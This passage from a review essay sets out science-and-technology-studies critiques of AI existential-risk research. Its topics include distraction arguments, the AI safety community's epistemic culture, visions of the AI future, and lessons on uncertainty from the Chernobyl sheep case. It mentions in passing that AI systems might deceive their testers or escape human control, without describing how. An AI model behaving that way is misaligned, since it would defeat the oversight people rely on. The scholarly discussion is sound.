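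This reply brought the two sides closer together, because in comparing one use of ethicists' time with another, Nordmann and Rip were doing the kind of weighing that Roache recommended. But the comparison requires some idea of how likely the remote outcome is, and Nordmann thinks people only pretend to know that. Armin Grunwald later took a middle position, accepting speculation about future technologies provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not call it applied ethics.

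Nordmann also suggested that critics need not decide which future is plausible, because they can question the visions behind the research that people are funding now. OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. That vision already guides a great deal of spending, so by Nordmann's test it deserves scrutiny today, a conclusion many later critics would not like. He would start by asking why anyone should want AGI, before discussing how to live with it.

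### The argument reaches AI

Crawford and Calo made a mild version of the argument. They described three common responses to worries about AI: companies comply with rules and good practice, designers build in the values of likely users, and philosophers conduct thought experiments, including one in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity. They called each response valuable but insufficient, and complained that thought experiments leave out too much. For example, commentators were asking whether a driverless car should hit one person to save five, but neglecting the question of whether to invest in driverless cars or public transport.

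Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study each system together with the institution that uses it. They described a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. Someone had to know how the hospital worked to understand this error. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so the records the model learned from rarely showed them among people who had needed further care.

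Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, suggested that attention had tilted towards the long term because superintelligence presents engineers with extremely interesting problems. He was speaking on *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, which works to prevent existential risks. He said that scientists who gather to assess a risk also tend to frame it in a way that calls for a technical solution, so the proposed answer to dangerous AI was normally more AI, built by engineers, and seldom less AI or control by politicians. He was more hopeful about the campaign against autonomous weapons because it called on the people in charge of armed forces to act.

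The tone changed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Two critical essays appeared on 6 June, a week after the statement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) took up Dourish and Bell's idea and argued that a frightening future can serve the same purpose as a pleasant one. She pointed out that Sam Altman signed the statement soon after suggesting that new European rules might force OpenAI to leave Europe. Those rules dealt with copyright, privacy and police use of AI, all present problems.

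The other essay, *Predicted benefits, proven harms* (McQuillan, 2023), called the discussion of AI a "smokescreen". McQuillan, a lecturer in computing at Goldsmiths in London, criticized hopeful predictions about AI as strongly as fearful ones. He argued that the harms of AI had been shown and its social benefits had not, so writers should stop mentioning its potential for good just to seem balanced. Distrusting both kinds of prediction is consistent, but calling the benefits speculative was an exaggeration even in 2023, when millions of people already relied on machine translation.

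In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a researcher on data and labour, try to explain how speculation gets into policy. They start with company research. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but it would not describe the data, so nobody outside could check. They argue that people who fear a catastrophe then cite such reports as evidence that AI is growing more powerful. Politicians respond by accepting voluntary promises from companies, and neglect wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages. Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who predict extinction, share a belief that companies are about to build something immensely powerful.

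Crawford's position had also hardened. In *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology interview from the time of GPT-4, she called the attention to AGI "an enormous distraction", a much stronger criticism than calling thought experiments valuable but insufficient. Stilgoe complained in 2024 that the subject "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

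Some AI researchers agree with these critics. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie wrote for Noema after the extinction statement, warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. It adds that work on these nearer problems could also help prevent longer-term existential risks.

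More recent versions keep the core of the argument, though some are kinder about motives. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes attending conferences on AGI as a sceptic and finding well-meaning experts instead of cynics and frauds. He objects to their vocabulary, because people who keep hearing that AI is a few years from surpassing them may trust fragile systems with work that those systems cannot do. Researchers at Stilgoe's university sought the views of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the answers suggest they are not concerned about such a threat. Bender had not softened by 2026, as her objection to the term "AI" shows.

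Public discussion may have changed more than the critics have. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) described a public that had moved on from existential risk and was using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If this is accurate, the critics' main complaint is less urgent than it was. The change would also be a chance to find out whether present harms get more attention when people talk less about extinction.

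### Four claims that critics run together

Burrell makes or hints at four claims in one short essay, and other critics combine them too. The claims depend on different facts, so some could be true and others false.

The argument depends on more than the seemingly obvious claim that *attention is limited*. Discussions of future and present AI must also draw on the same supply of attention, and that supply must not grow when talk of the future gets louder. If that talk stopped, the freed attention would also have to go to present harms, but it might go to unrelated topics such as football or tax policy.

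These conditions may hold in one place and fail in another. A legislature has a fixed number of sitting days, but academic ethics can expand, as Nordmann and Rip's own figures show. Six years after a well-known call for more work on the ethics of nanotechnology, the subject had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers. Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic, but they also recognised that the promises surrounding nanotechnology had attracted ethicists to it. Researchers have begun to measure how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public concern. Even if the warnings do divert attention, Roache's question remains, because the diversion is a mistake only if the attention would have done more good elsewhere.

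Burrell also argues that "something not-quite-yet realized cannot be disproven". This is true of a claim about the future that has no date and implies nothing anyone could observe in the meantime, and "AI could one day cause human extinction" comes close to being such a claim. But more specific predictions can be checked, as Burrell's own examples show. She compares Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk's that self-driving cars would soon replace human drivers, with what had happened by 2023.

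A claim that nobody can refute today may still be correct, and people can have good reasons to believe it. Climate scientists cannot observe the year 2100, but they can test their models against existing measurements. The objection that predictions about future AI cannot be refuted today therefore succeeds against AI risk researchers only if no present evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests, bears on their predictions. The same objection applies equally to anyone who asserts that superintelligence will never exist.

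A more political claim is that locating power in the machine hides its owners. Burrell and Crawford both illustrate this with the *Wizard of Oz*, in which a frightening apparition turns out to be a man behind a curtain pulling levers. Crawford and the historian of science Alex Campolo call the belief that sustains the illusion "enchanted determinism". People see AI as both magical and able to make startlingly accurate predictions, and conclude that they cannot understand it and governments cannot regulate it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, which draws partly on STS, argues that AI systems have no intentions of their own. On this view, saying that a system "decided" something diverts attention from the company or public authority that built or deployed it.

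This argument is right only if people who hear that a machine is dangerous become less inclined to blame its owner. Sometimes they probably do, but the opposite reaction is also common. English and American courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for any injury it causes, even if the keeper took every care, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. Critics also don't need Rehak's view that AI systems lack agency, since a company that releases a system it cannot predict is responsible for releasing it, whether or not the system has intentions. It matters more whether the person giving the warning also says who is building the machine and who could stop them, and the 2023 statement on extinction named neither.

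Critics are at their most suspicious when they claim that warnings about AI advertise it. Nordmann and Rip had noticed something similar in nanotechnology, where the most visionary promoters were the first to ask for ethical debate, and philosophers who took part made the promoters' promises more credible. Burrell suspects that technology leaders who sign alarming statements are "alleging AI superpowers".

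This could be a claim about effects or about motives. As a claim about effects, it is true only if investors or customers take "this might kill everyone" as a sign of quality, and if the gain exceeds the losses from frightening other customers, potential employees and regulators. As a claim about motives, it is true only if companies issue warnings for that reason, which is harder to show. Salvaggio, who dislikes the warnings, does not think the people in the AI risk community are cynics. Some who signed the 2023 statement, such as Bill McKibben, had no AI to sell. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the three who called existential risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google, so someone with a commercial interest in AI can argue on either side.

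Anthropic employees said publicly that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The writer Cal Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligence. If he is right, the employees were overstating what their company can do, even if they were sincere; otherwise, they were telling the public something it needed to know. An outsider therefore has to judge what the technology can do before deciding whether such a statement is an advertisement or a warning.

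None of the four claims is evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because warnings of one could be correct even if they use up attention, shield companies from blame and raise share prices.

### Do the critics inflate the technology too?

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel accused critics of technology of helping to sell it. He used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about what its product can do but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. His targets included researchers in and around his own field who had won grants to study the social effects of one "emerging" technology after another. He also borrowed the phrase "wishful worries" from another historian, David Brock, who uses it for problems that people would be lucky to have.

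AI risk researchers are guilty of criti-hype if companies cannot build the systems these researchers fear, but whether companies can is in dispute. The charge can also apply to critics of present harms. McQuillan writes, in what he admits are crude terms, that AI "can decide which humans are disposable". This gives the software a power that belongs to the officials who act on its output, the same mistake that Burrell and Crawford warn against. McQuillan also says that the real danger is an alliance between Silicon Valley and the far right, which governments in crisis will find appealing. This forecast may be right, but he objects when others let forecasts draw attention from everyday harms.

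Other critics of present harms avoid the problem, because the damage they describe does not depend on the technology working. Crawford and Calo cite a study which found that Chicago's algorithm for identifying people likely to be involved in a shooting made the police more likely to target those people and did not reduce crime. Hanna and Bender describe employers who lay off writers on the assumption that AI can do their jobs, then rehire them at lower pay to correct the software's output.

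Critics who are determined not to sound like salespeople can underrate the technology. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and wrote that the models could not reason. Rehak wrote that such models can only imitate the style of a text. Neither description fits systems that can do work that would take a skilled programmer a day. The documented cases of wrongful arrest and underpaid labour are still real, but some present harms grow as AI improves, and critics who assume that AI does not work are likely to notice this late. Fake images become more convincing, and employers who once had to rehire the people they laid off may no longer need to.

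## Studies of how AI risk researchers make uncertain futures credible

AI risk researchers warn of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so they must persuade one another, and then governments, without a past case to point to. The critics discussed so far mostly ask how such warnings affect public debate. A smaller group of scholars ask how people came to believe the warnings. They have studied forums, journal articles, manifestos and chief executives' essays, using ideas that earlier STS scholars developed to study physicists, biologists and nuclear planners.

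### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

An *epistemic culture* is the set of practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made the term well known with a 1999 book that compared particle physicists with molecular biologists and concluded that scientists have no single way of knowing things. The physicists worked in very large collaborations and spent much of their effort understanding the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at their own benches, and when an experiment failed, they usually varied the procedure and tried again without first finding out why.

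Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues applied the idea to AI risk researchers in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They started from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange until the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and methods. The groups were drawn together by an interest in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that safeguarding the distant future is a central moral duty. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, they analysed four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

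The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. Career advice from the website 80,000 Hours gives such a student a reason to choose AI. The site compares problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and lists jobs working on them. If the student later doubts the premise, her friendships and salary may already depend on it.

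The other three sites turn a shared belief into something outsiders can cite or join. Forecasters put a probability on an event that many would otherwise dismiss as science fiction. Researchers post papers online without waiting for peer review, and others quickly build on them. Prizes attract newcomers to questions that the community has already framed. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its estimates by a large enough margin, but collapsed before it could pay anyone. The contest spread the fund's way of posing the question, though it also encouraged people to challenge the fund's estimates.

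Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so they cannot say which of these practices are unique to AI safety. Mathematicians also compete for prizes, economists circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, and scholars of AI's present harms have their own conferences, funders and reading lists. The researchers also started from one donor's grants, which made them likely to find people close to effective altruism. Ahmed has since said that most of the people she interviewed were earnest and not all were effective altruists. She had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community.

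Some safety researchers accept much of this criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adopts the view of Ahmed and her colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and that members may end up thinking alike. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their own work. Outsiders could then challenge a claim without belonging to the network that produced it.

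*From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to measure how often authors in the community discussed each kind of risk in their online writing. The discussion shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and shifted further in that direction, but by less, after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks and did not split into camps. The shift suggests that the community is not a closed group repeating its founding texts, although it could reflect public attention as well as new evidence.

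### What 81 papers left out

Much of the community's writing never appears in a journal, but Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined papers that did because they expected peer review to have tested the quality of the arguments. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 after reading the abstracts. They dropped another 29 while reading the full papers, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

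Many of the papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, and their authors tended to assume that this would happen without showing how. That criticism of those papers is fair, but some of the best-known arguments about the risk do not depend on consciousness. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), an essay hostile to most speculation about AI, summarises one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system pursuing a fixed objective very effectively could become impossible to control without having any will to power.

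Researchers also very often calculated dates and probabilities. One philosopher argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Several papers cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make a guess look objective and its author look like an expert, and that stating a probability implies a duty to act. The survey figure was less reliable than it looked, since a later survey led by the same researcher, Katja Grace, put the date at 2047. But giving a number also makes it easier to hold forecasters to account, and Nordmann and Rip had called for such accountability from people who make promises about technology.

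Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data, server farms and politics. They described AI as if it were an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow. In one of the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that any route to better AI will eventually be limited by resources and the laws of physics. Another author, Leggett, compared runaway AI to the corporate economy, which already steers people's behaviour in pursuit of a return on capital.

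Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a set of questions for analysts and policy makers to ask about any account of existential risk from AI. They include:

- Does the account rely on games and benchmarks as proof of progress?
- Does it switch from AI to AGI, and what would show that AGI had arrived?
- Does it assume that abilities will grow steadily, exponentially or only under certain conditions?
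- Does it consider ownership, infrastructure and regulation?
- Do the authors or their employers gain from drawing attention to AI?

These are good questions, and most apply equally well to a prediction that AI will remain harmless. Only the question about who gains concerns the speaker more than the argument.

The review's finding about omissions describes the 81 papers in its sample better than it describes the field. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some publications and views, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their search terms would also miss laboratory studies of AI misbehavior that don't mention extinction. Some researchers in the same community do study chips closely, because governments could restrict dangerous AI by controlling the hardware, but much of that work appears in research institute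 reports.

Bareis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories that policy makers must prioritise. This conclusion does not follow from the omissions. Ignoring the supply of chips leaves a gap in a paper's argument, but the gap matters only if filling it would change the result. A chip shortage could delay a dangerous system by ten years without making it any safer. Bareis and colleagues also describe the omissions as strategic ignorance, McGoey's term for ignorance that serves a purpose. But they document only the omissions themselves, which could equally come from the habits of computer scientists and philosophers who were never trained to think about supply chains.

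### Visions of the future, including the critics' own

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term *sociotechnical imaginary* in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It means a shared, publicly performed vision of the future that ties a technology to a social order. The technology was much the same in both countries, but their leaders had different ideas of the government's role. American leaders presented the state as the regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean leaders presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation.

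Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, used the concept to compare three groups that disagree about AI risk. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group and examined its vision of the future, its social values, the role it gives to science, and how much of that future people can still change. A 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people who fear an existential catastrophe. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, represents critics of present harms.

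| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future** | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| **Social values** | Safety and survival | Ambition, markets, individual achievement | Care, shared authorship, redistribution of power |
| **Science and technology** | Can slip out of human hands | Can solve any material problem | Political; sometimes best not built |
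| **Who can change course** | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs whom regulators leave alone | Communities that organise and refuse |

The DAIR column is a useful reminder that critics have visions of the future too, though they often treat such visions as something only other people have. DAIR wants researchers to pay participants for their work and to involve communities from the first idea to the final publication. It also says that its members "dare to imagine better futures". These are proposals for a social order, and people can ask who holds this vision, who funds it, and which possibilities it leaves out, just as critics ask about MIRI's.

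Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion, that all three texts are deterministic, is weaker. They base it on the fact that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This is an odd kind of determinism, because it assumes that people can change the outcome. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or risk an early death assumes that the patient can stop. MIRI likewise assumes that governments can choose when it calls for an international "off switch". MIRI may be wrong about the danger, or too quick to rule out other remedies, but these are different faults from believing that technology develops by its own logic.

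Three texts are also limited evidence for describing three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev present their study as a snapshot. They find traces of similar thinking in policy, such as a 2023 US executive order that based regulation on the amount of computation used in training, but they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policy makers. Their criticism that the government relied too much on hardware is in tension with the review of 81 papers, in which Bareis and colleagues criticize risk researchers for ignoring hardware.

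The two studies even disagree about which side Andreessen is on, and a history of how an idea gained influence has to distinguish its promoters from its opponents. Bareis and colleagues name him among the people who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that he considers worries about existential risk harmful to progress, and his manifesto supports their reading.

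### Who counts as an expert

Early warnings about AI gained much of their publicity from people who did not study it. *Exploring Expanding Expertise* (2019), by the STS scholar Vassilis Galanos, examines this pattern from 2014 to 2018. The "prestigious commentators" in the study included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Galanos argued that such figures relied on authority earned in other fields when they spoke about AI, where they had no comparable record. Musk's 2014 remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon" was widely repeated because of his reputation.

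The argument lost some of its force in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio, whose research made modern AI possible, signed the statement on extinction. It still has some force because someone who knows how to train a neural network may know little about how hospitals, armies or labour markets will use one, as Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists showed. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that policy makers should turn to experts on the social aspects of AI equally, if not first. That is good advice for questions about employment or policing, but sociologists have no special authority on more technical questions, such as whether a trained system will deceive the people testing it.

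Heads of AI companies have a different claim to be heard, because they are building the systems. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Both are mainly hopeful. Barkett extends the idea of an imaginary from states to private firms, which now define the future of AI without answering to voters, and finds four techniques in both essays:

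- *Disowning prophecy while practising it.* Amodei says that he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- *Making AGI look like the next step in history.* Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. His phrase "deep learning worked" leaves out the people who chose to fund it.
- *Conceding a risk and moving on.* Altman raises the loss of jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
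- *Appearing indispensable.* Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, so each company seems to act for humanity.

Barkett concludes that these firms' position pushes their leaders to write this way, whatever their personalities. Two essays cannot establish that, and Barkett concedes that shared market pressures or imitation may explain part of the resemblance. Barkett also thinks no other company occupies quite the same position, so there is nothing to compare them with. The study has no evidence about how readers reacted.

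Almost anything an executive writes could also count as confirming Barkett's argument, because Amodei would be hyping AI if he ignored the risks and absorbing criticism if he admitted them. Barkett anticipates this problem and proposes testing whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei does better on that test than Barkett allows, because he lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the need for data and the slowness of the physical world, and uses them to bound his predictions. Barkett recognises this as a real analytical effort but still treats its effect as rhetorical.

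Barkett argues that the two executives' visions should not substitute for a wider public discussion. This objection would stand even if every prediction came true, and Barkett does not claim that either executive is wrong about AI.

### Does a social history refute a belief?

Under a founding rule of the sociology of science, these studies do not debunk the beliefs they explain. A belief can seem less likely to be true once people learn that it spread through campus groups, rich donors and science fiction, but true beliefs have social causes too. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor objected that scholars looked for social causes when a belief was false and treated true beliefs as needing no such explanation. He proposed the *symmetry principle*, under which the same types of cause should explain both. For example, people who correctly believe that the Earth orbits the Sun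 learned it from teachers they trusted, in schools that depended on funding.

Quantum mechanics is a harder case. In 1971 the historian Paul Forman argued that German physicists gave up strict causality after the First World War partly because the surrounding intellectual culture had turned against it. Historians still dispute this. Even if Forman was right, the theory those physicists accepted has passed every experimental test since. Its social history would explain why they were ready to accept it, but the evidence for its truth comes from the experiments.

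Arguments from origins are common in the dispute over AI. Grba connects ideas about superintelligence to science fiction, religious longing and "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines the finding that AI safety is an epistemic community with a claim by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace the movement to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they link to a second wave of eugenics.

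If this genealogy is accurate, it would be a good reason to examine the movement's values, such as whose survival it has in mind and what kind of people it hopes will populate the future. It would not be evidence of whether an AI system can escape human control. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers now use to expose racial discrimination.

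The fear of losing control of machines is also decades older than effective altruism, so recent donors and forums alone cannot explain it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing the catastrophe of their dominance nearer.

Direct objections are more useful because people can check them. Grba also complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would come into existence. Readers can check this against the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, which describes several possible routes, and judge whether any of them is convincing. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is also direct. It gives reasons to doubt that AI will keep improving, and their strength doesn't depend on who first predicted that it would.

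The social history of a belief does matter in a more limited way, because it affects how much weight expert agreement deserves. Suppose 100 experts agree that AI could cause extinction. If each reached this view separately, their agreement is substantial evidence. If 90 of them adopted it from the same few authors, it is much weaker evidence, however sincere they are. The field's heavy reliance on trust and reputation is therefore a reason to discount surveys and lists of signatories, including the list under the 2023 statement on extinction, but not experiments that outsiders can repeat.

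People in the field know about this problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The interviewer asked participants to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. This request cannot undo years of shared reading, but it at least separates conclusions participants reached themselves from views they had heard.

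Bloor also required sociologists to apply their methods to themselves. Ahmed and her colleagues published in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about the ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can say. They may well be right, but contributors to an issue on that theme also share an outlook, colleagues and reading lists, as AI safety researchers do. This doesn't make them wrong about AI safety, just as their findings don't make AI safety researchers wrong about AI.

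### Money, membership and who decides

The studies are most informative about which questions get asked. Wealthy donors helped to build the field. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, its researchers formed an intellectual community outside universities, which freed them from some of academia's problems but may have lost them some of its strengths. The community outlived the Future Fund's collapse, so it did not depend on a single donor. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that work based on the promise of AGI now receives far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI, and that philanthropists pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms. She also said about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety. She gave no funding figures, and a fifth is hard to interpret without knowing how she classified people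 or what share would be fair.

The evidence on membership is more consistent. Ahmed found that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. Bareis and colleagues found that the 81 papers they studied were written by people from a similar mix of fields, with few contributions from the social sciences. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, which is consistent with these findings.

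This narrowness can undermine risk researchers' own aims. A catastrophe caused by AI would begin in an organisation whose managers were under pressure to release a product, and it would depend partly on whether employees reported a fault and regulators understood it. Sociologists have studied such failures for decades. Diane Vaughan's well-known study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, for example, showed how NASA's engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the shuttle's seals as normal. A field that recruits mainly from technical subjects is likely to be better at finding technical faults in a model than organisational faults in the company that runs it.

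A narrow community can still estimate a risk correctly, but that does not entitle it to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. *Whose Safety?* points out that AI companies design their safety frameworks for catastrophic risks internally, not through democratic deliberation. Even if a company knew that its next system had exactly one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe, somebody would still have to decide whether to run it, and the people who would live with the result have had little say in who decides.

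## The argument within STS for taking ignorance seriously

For most new technologies, nobody can give an exact probability of catastrophe. One tradition in STS has complained for more than thirty years that governments and their scientific advisers act as if they can. Its members studied nuclear power, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops, and found that official assessments covered the dangers experts could calculate and left out those nobody had thought of. They wanted people to give the unknown more attention, whereas most critics of AI risk research want them to give it less.

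### Four ways of not knowing

Risk assessors usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the formula R = p × C. If a factory has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost £10 million, the risk is £10,000 a year. The formula only works when someone knows both numbers. Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, distinguished this situation from three others. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, argued that policy advisers still confuse them:

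- *Risk*: people know what could happen and how likely it is.
- *Uncertainty*: people know what could happen but not how likely it is.
- *Ignorance*: some important effects have not occurred to anyone, so people do not know which questions to ask.
- *Indeterminacy*: the outcome is still open, because it depends on conditions that experts do not control or have forgotten they assumed.

Indeterminacy is the least familiar of the four conditions. In a British dispute around 1980, government advisers judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers used it correctly. Farm workers replied that they often lacked the protective clothing and could not choose the weather. Further tests on the chemical would not have revealed how people would spray it. Wynne complains that officials reduce all four to risk, and that when they do admit uncertainty, they assume a little more research will bring the problem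 under control.

Nuclear safety, an example in Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, shows how far a calculated risk can be from experience. Regulators' models suggested that a given reactor would release a large amount of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the actual rate was more than one in every 4,000 years of reactor operation. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means roughly one major release every ten years. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns as one event, because a single tsunami caused all three, halves the rate, but it is still more than 100 times what the models suggested.

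Stirling, who studies science policy, sorts incomplete knowledge by how confident people can be about the probabilities and about the possible outcomes. This produces a matrix of four categories, three of which are risk, uncertainty and ignorance, with much the same meanings as Wynne's. The fourth is *ambiguity*, in which people disagree about what counts as a harm or a benefit, or about which options to compare.

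Writing in *Nature* in 2010, Stirling accepted that risk assessment works well for things like airline safety statistics and familiar diseases, but he objected to its use everywhere else. He collected 63 studies that put a price on the damage different energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, but together their results differed so widely that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. He wanted advisers to present several interpretations and explain what each one assumes, as members of the Bank of England's interest rate committee do when they disagree. British civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", though their minister, Mo Mowlam, saw the value of the approach immediately.

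### How a three-week ban lasted 26 years

The best-known case in this tradition is that of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, described in Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. Officials promised the farmers that a ban would last three weeks, and their arithmetic was correct. Nisbet (2026) gives the figures in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. On 13 May 1986, after storms had brought fallout from Chernobyl, officials found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian hills, above the legal limit of 1,000. Lambs excrete caesium quickly enough to halve the amount in their bodies about every 12 days. At that rate, a lamb at 1,500 would fall below the limit in about a week and reach about 450 in three.

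The calculation assumed that the lambs were now eating clean grass, as they would have been on clay. Scientists had studied the peaty soils of the hills too, but they had measured only erosion and how deep caesium sank. This was ignorance in Wynne's sense, because nobody had asked the question that mattered, which was whether plants could still absorb the caesium. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions had initially covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of those in the United Kingdom.

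Scientists kept telling farmers to hold on to their lambs because the contamination would soon fall. Farmers who took this advice ran short of grass and lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Wynne also describes a trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, in which scientists fenced sheep into small hillside plots. The farmers warned that sheep that normally roamed open hills would lose condition in a pen and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, but later quietly abandoned the trial because of the problem the farmers had predicted.

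Overconfidence also damaged trust on other matters. Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated much of the same area. According to Nisbet, nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands before Chernobyl, so officials had no earlier record to show the farmers. Farmers did come to trust a local research institute whose scientists spoke plainly and were open about what they did not know. *The science of the lambs*, a chapter on the case, quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

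People sometimes draw too broad a conclusion from this case. The farmers could have saved the bentonite trial and improved the advice on selling, but they could not have worked out from their knowledge of sheep how caesium behaves in peat. Collins and Evans re-examined the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as part of a theory of expertise that sometimes favours more public involvement and sometimes less. They regarded the farmers as experts without formal qualifications, which is a good reason to consult farmers about sheep but not to consult everyone on every question.

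For 26 years, the restrictions depended on whether a sheep exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The Food Standards Agency then asked how much radiation a person who ate a lot of lamb would receive. Nisbet reports that the answer was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well below the 1 millisievert that regulators allow the public from planned sources such as nuclear sites. The agency concluded that the restrictions were out of proportion to the risk and lifted the last of them in June 2012. Officials who admit ignorance therefore also need to keep checking whether their precautions are still justified.

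### Deciding before the effects are known

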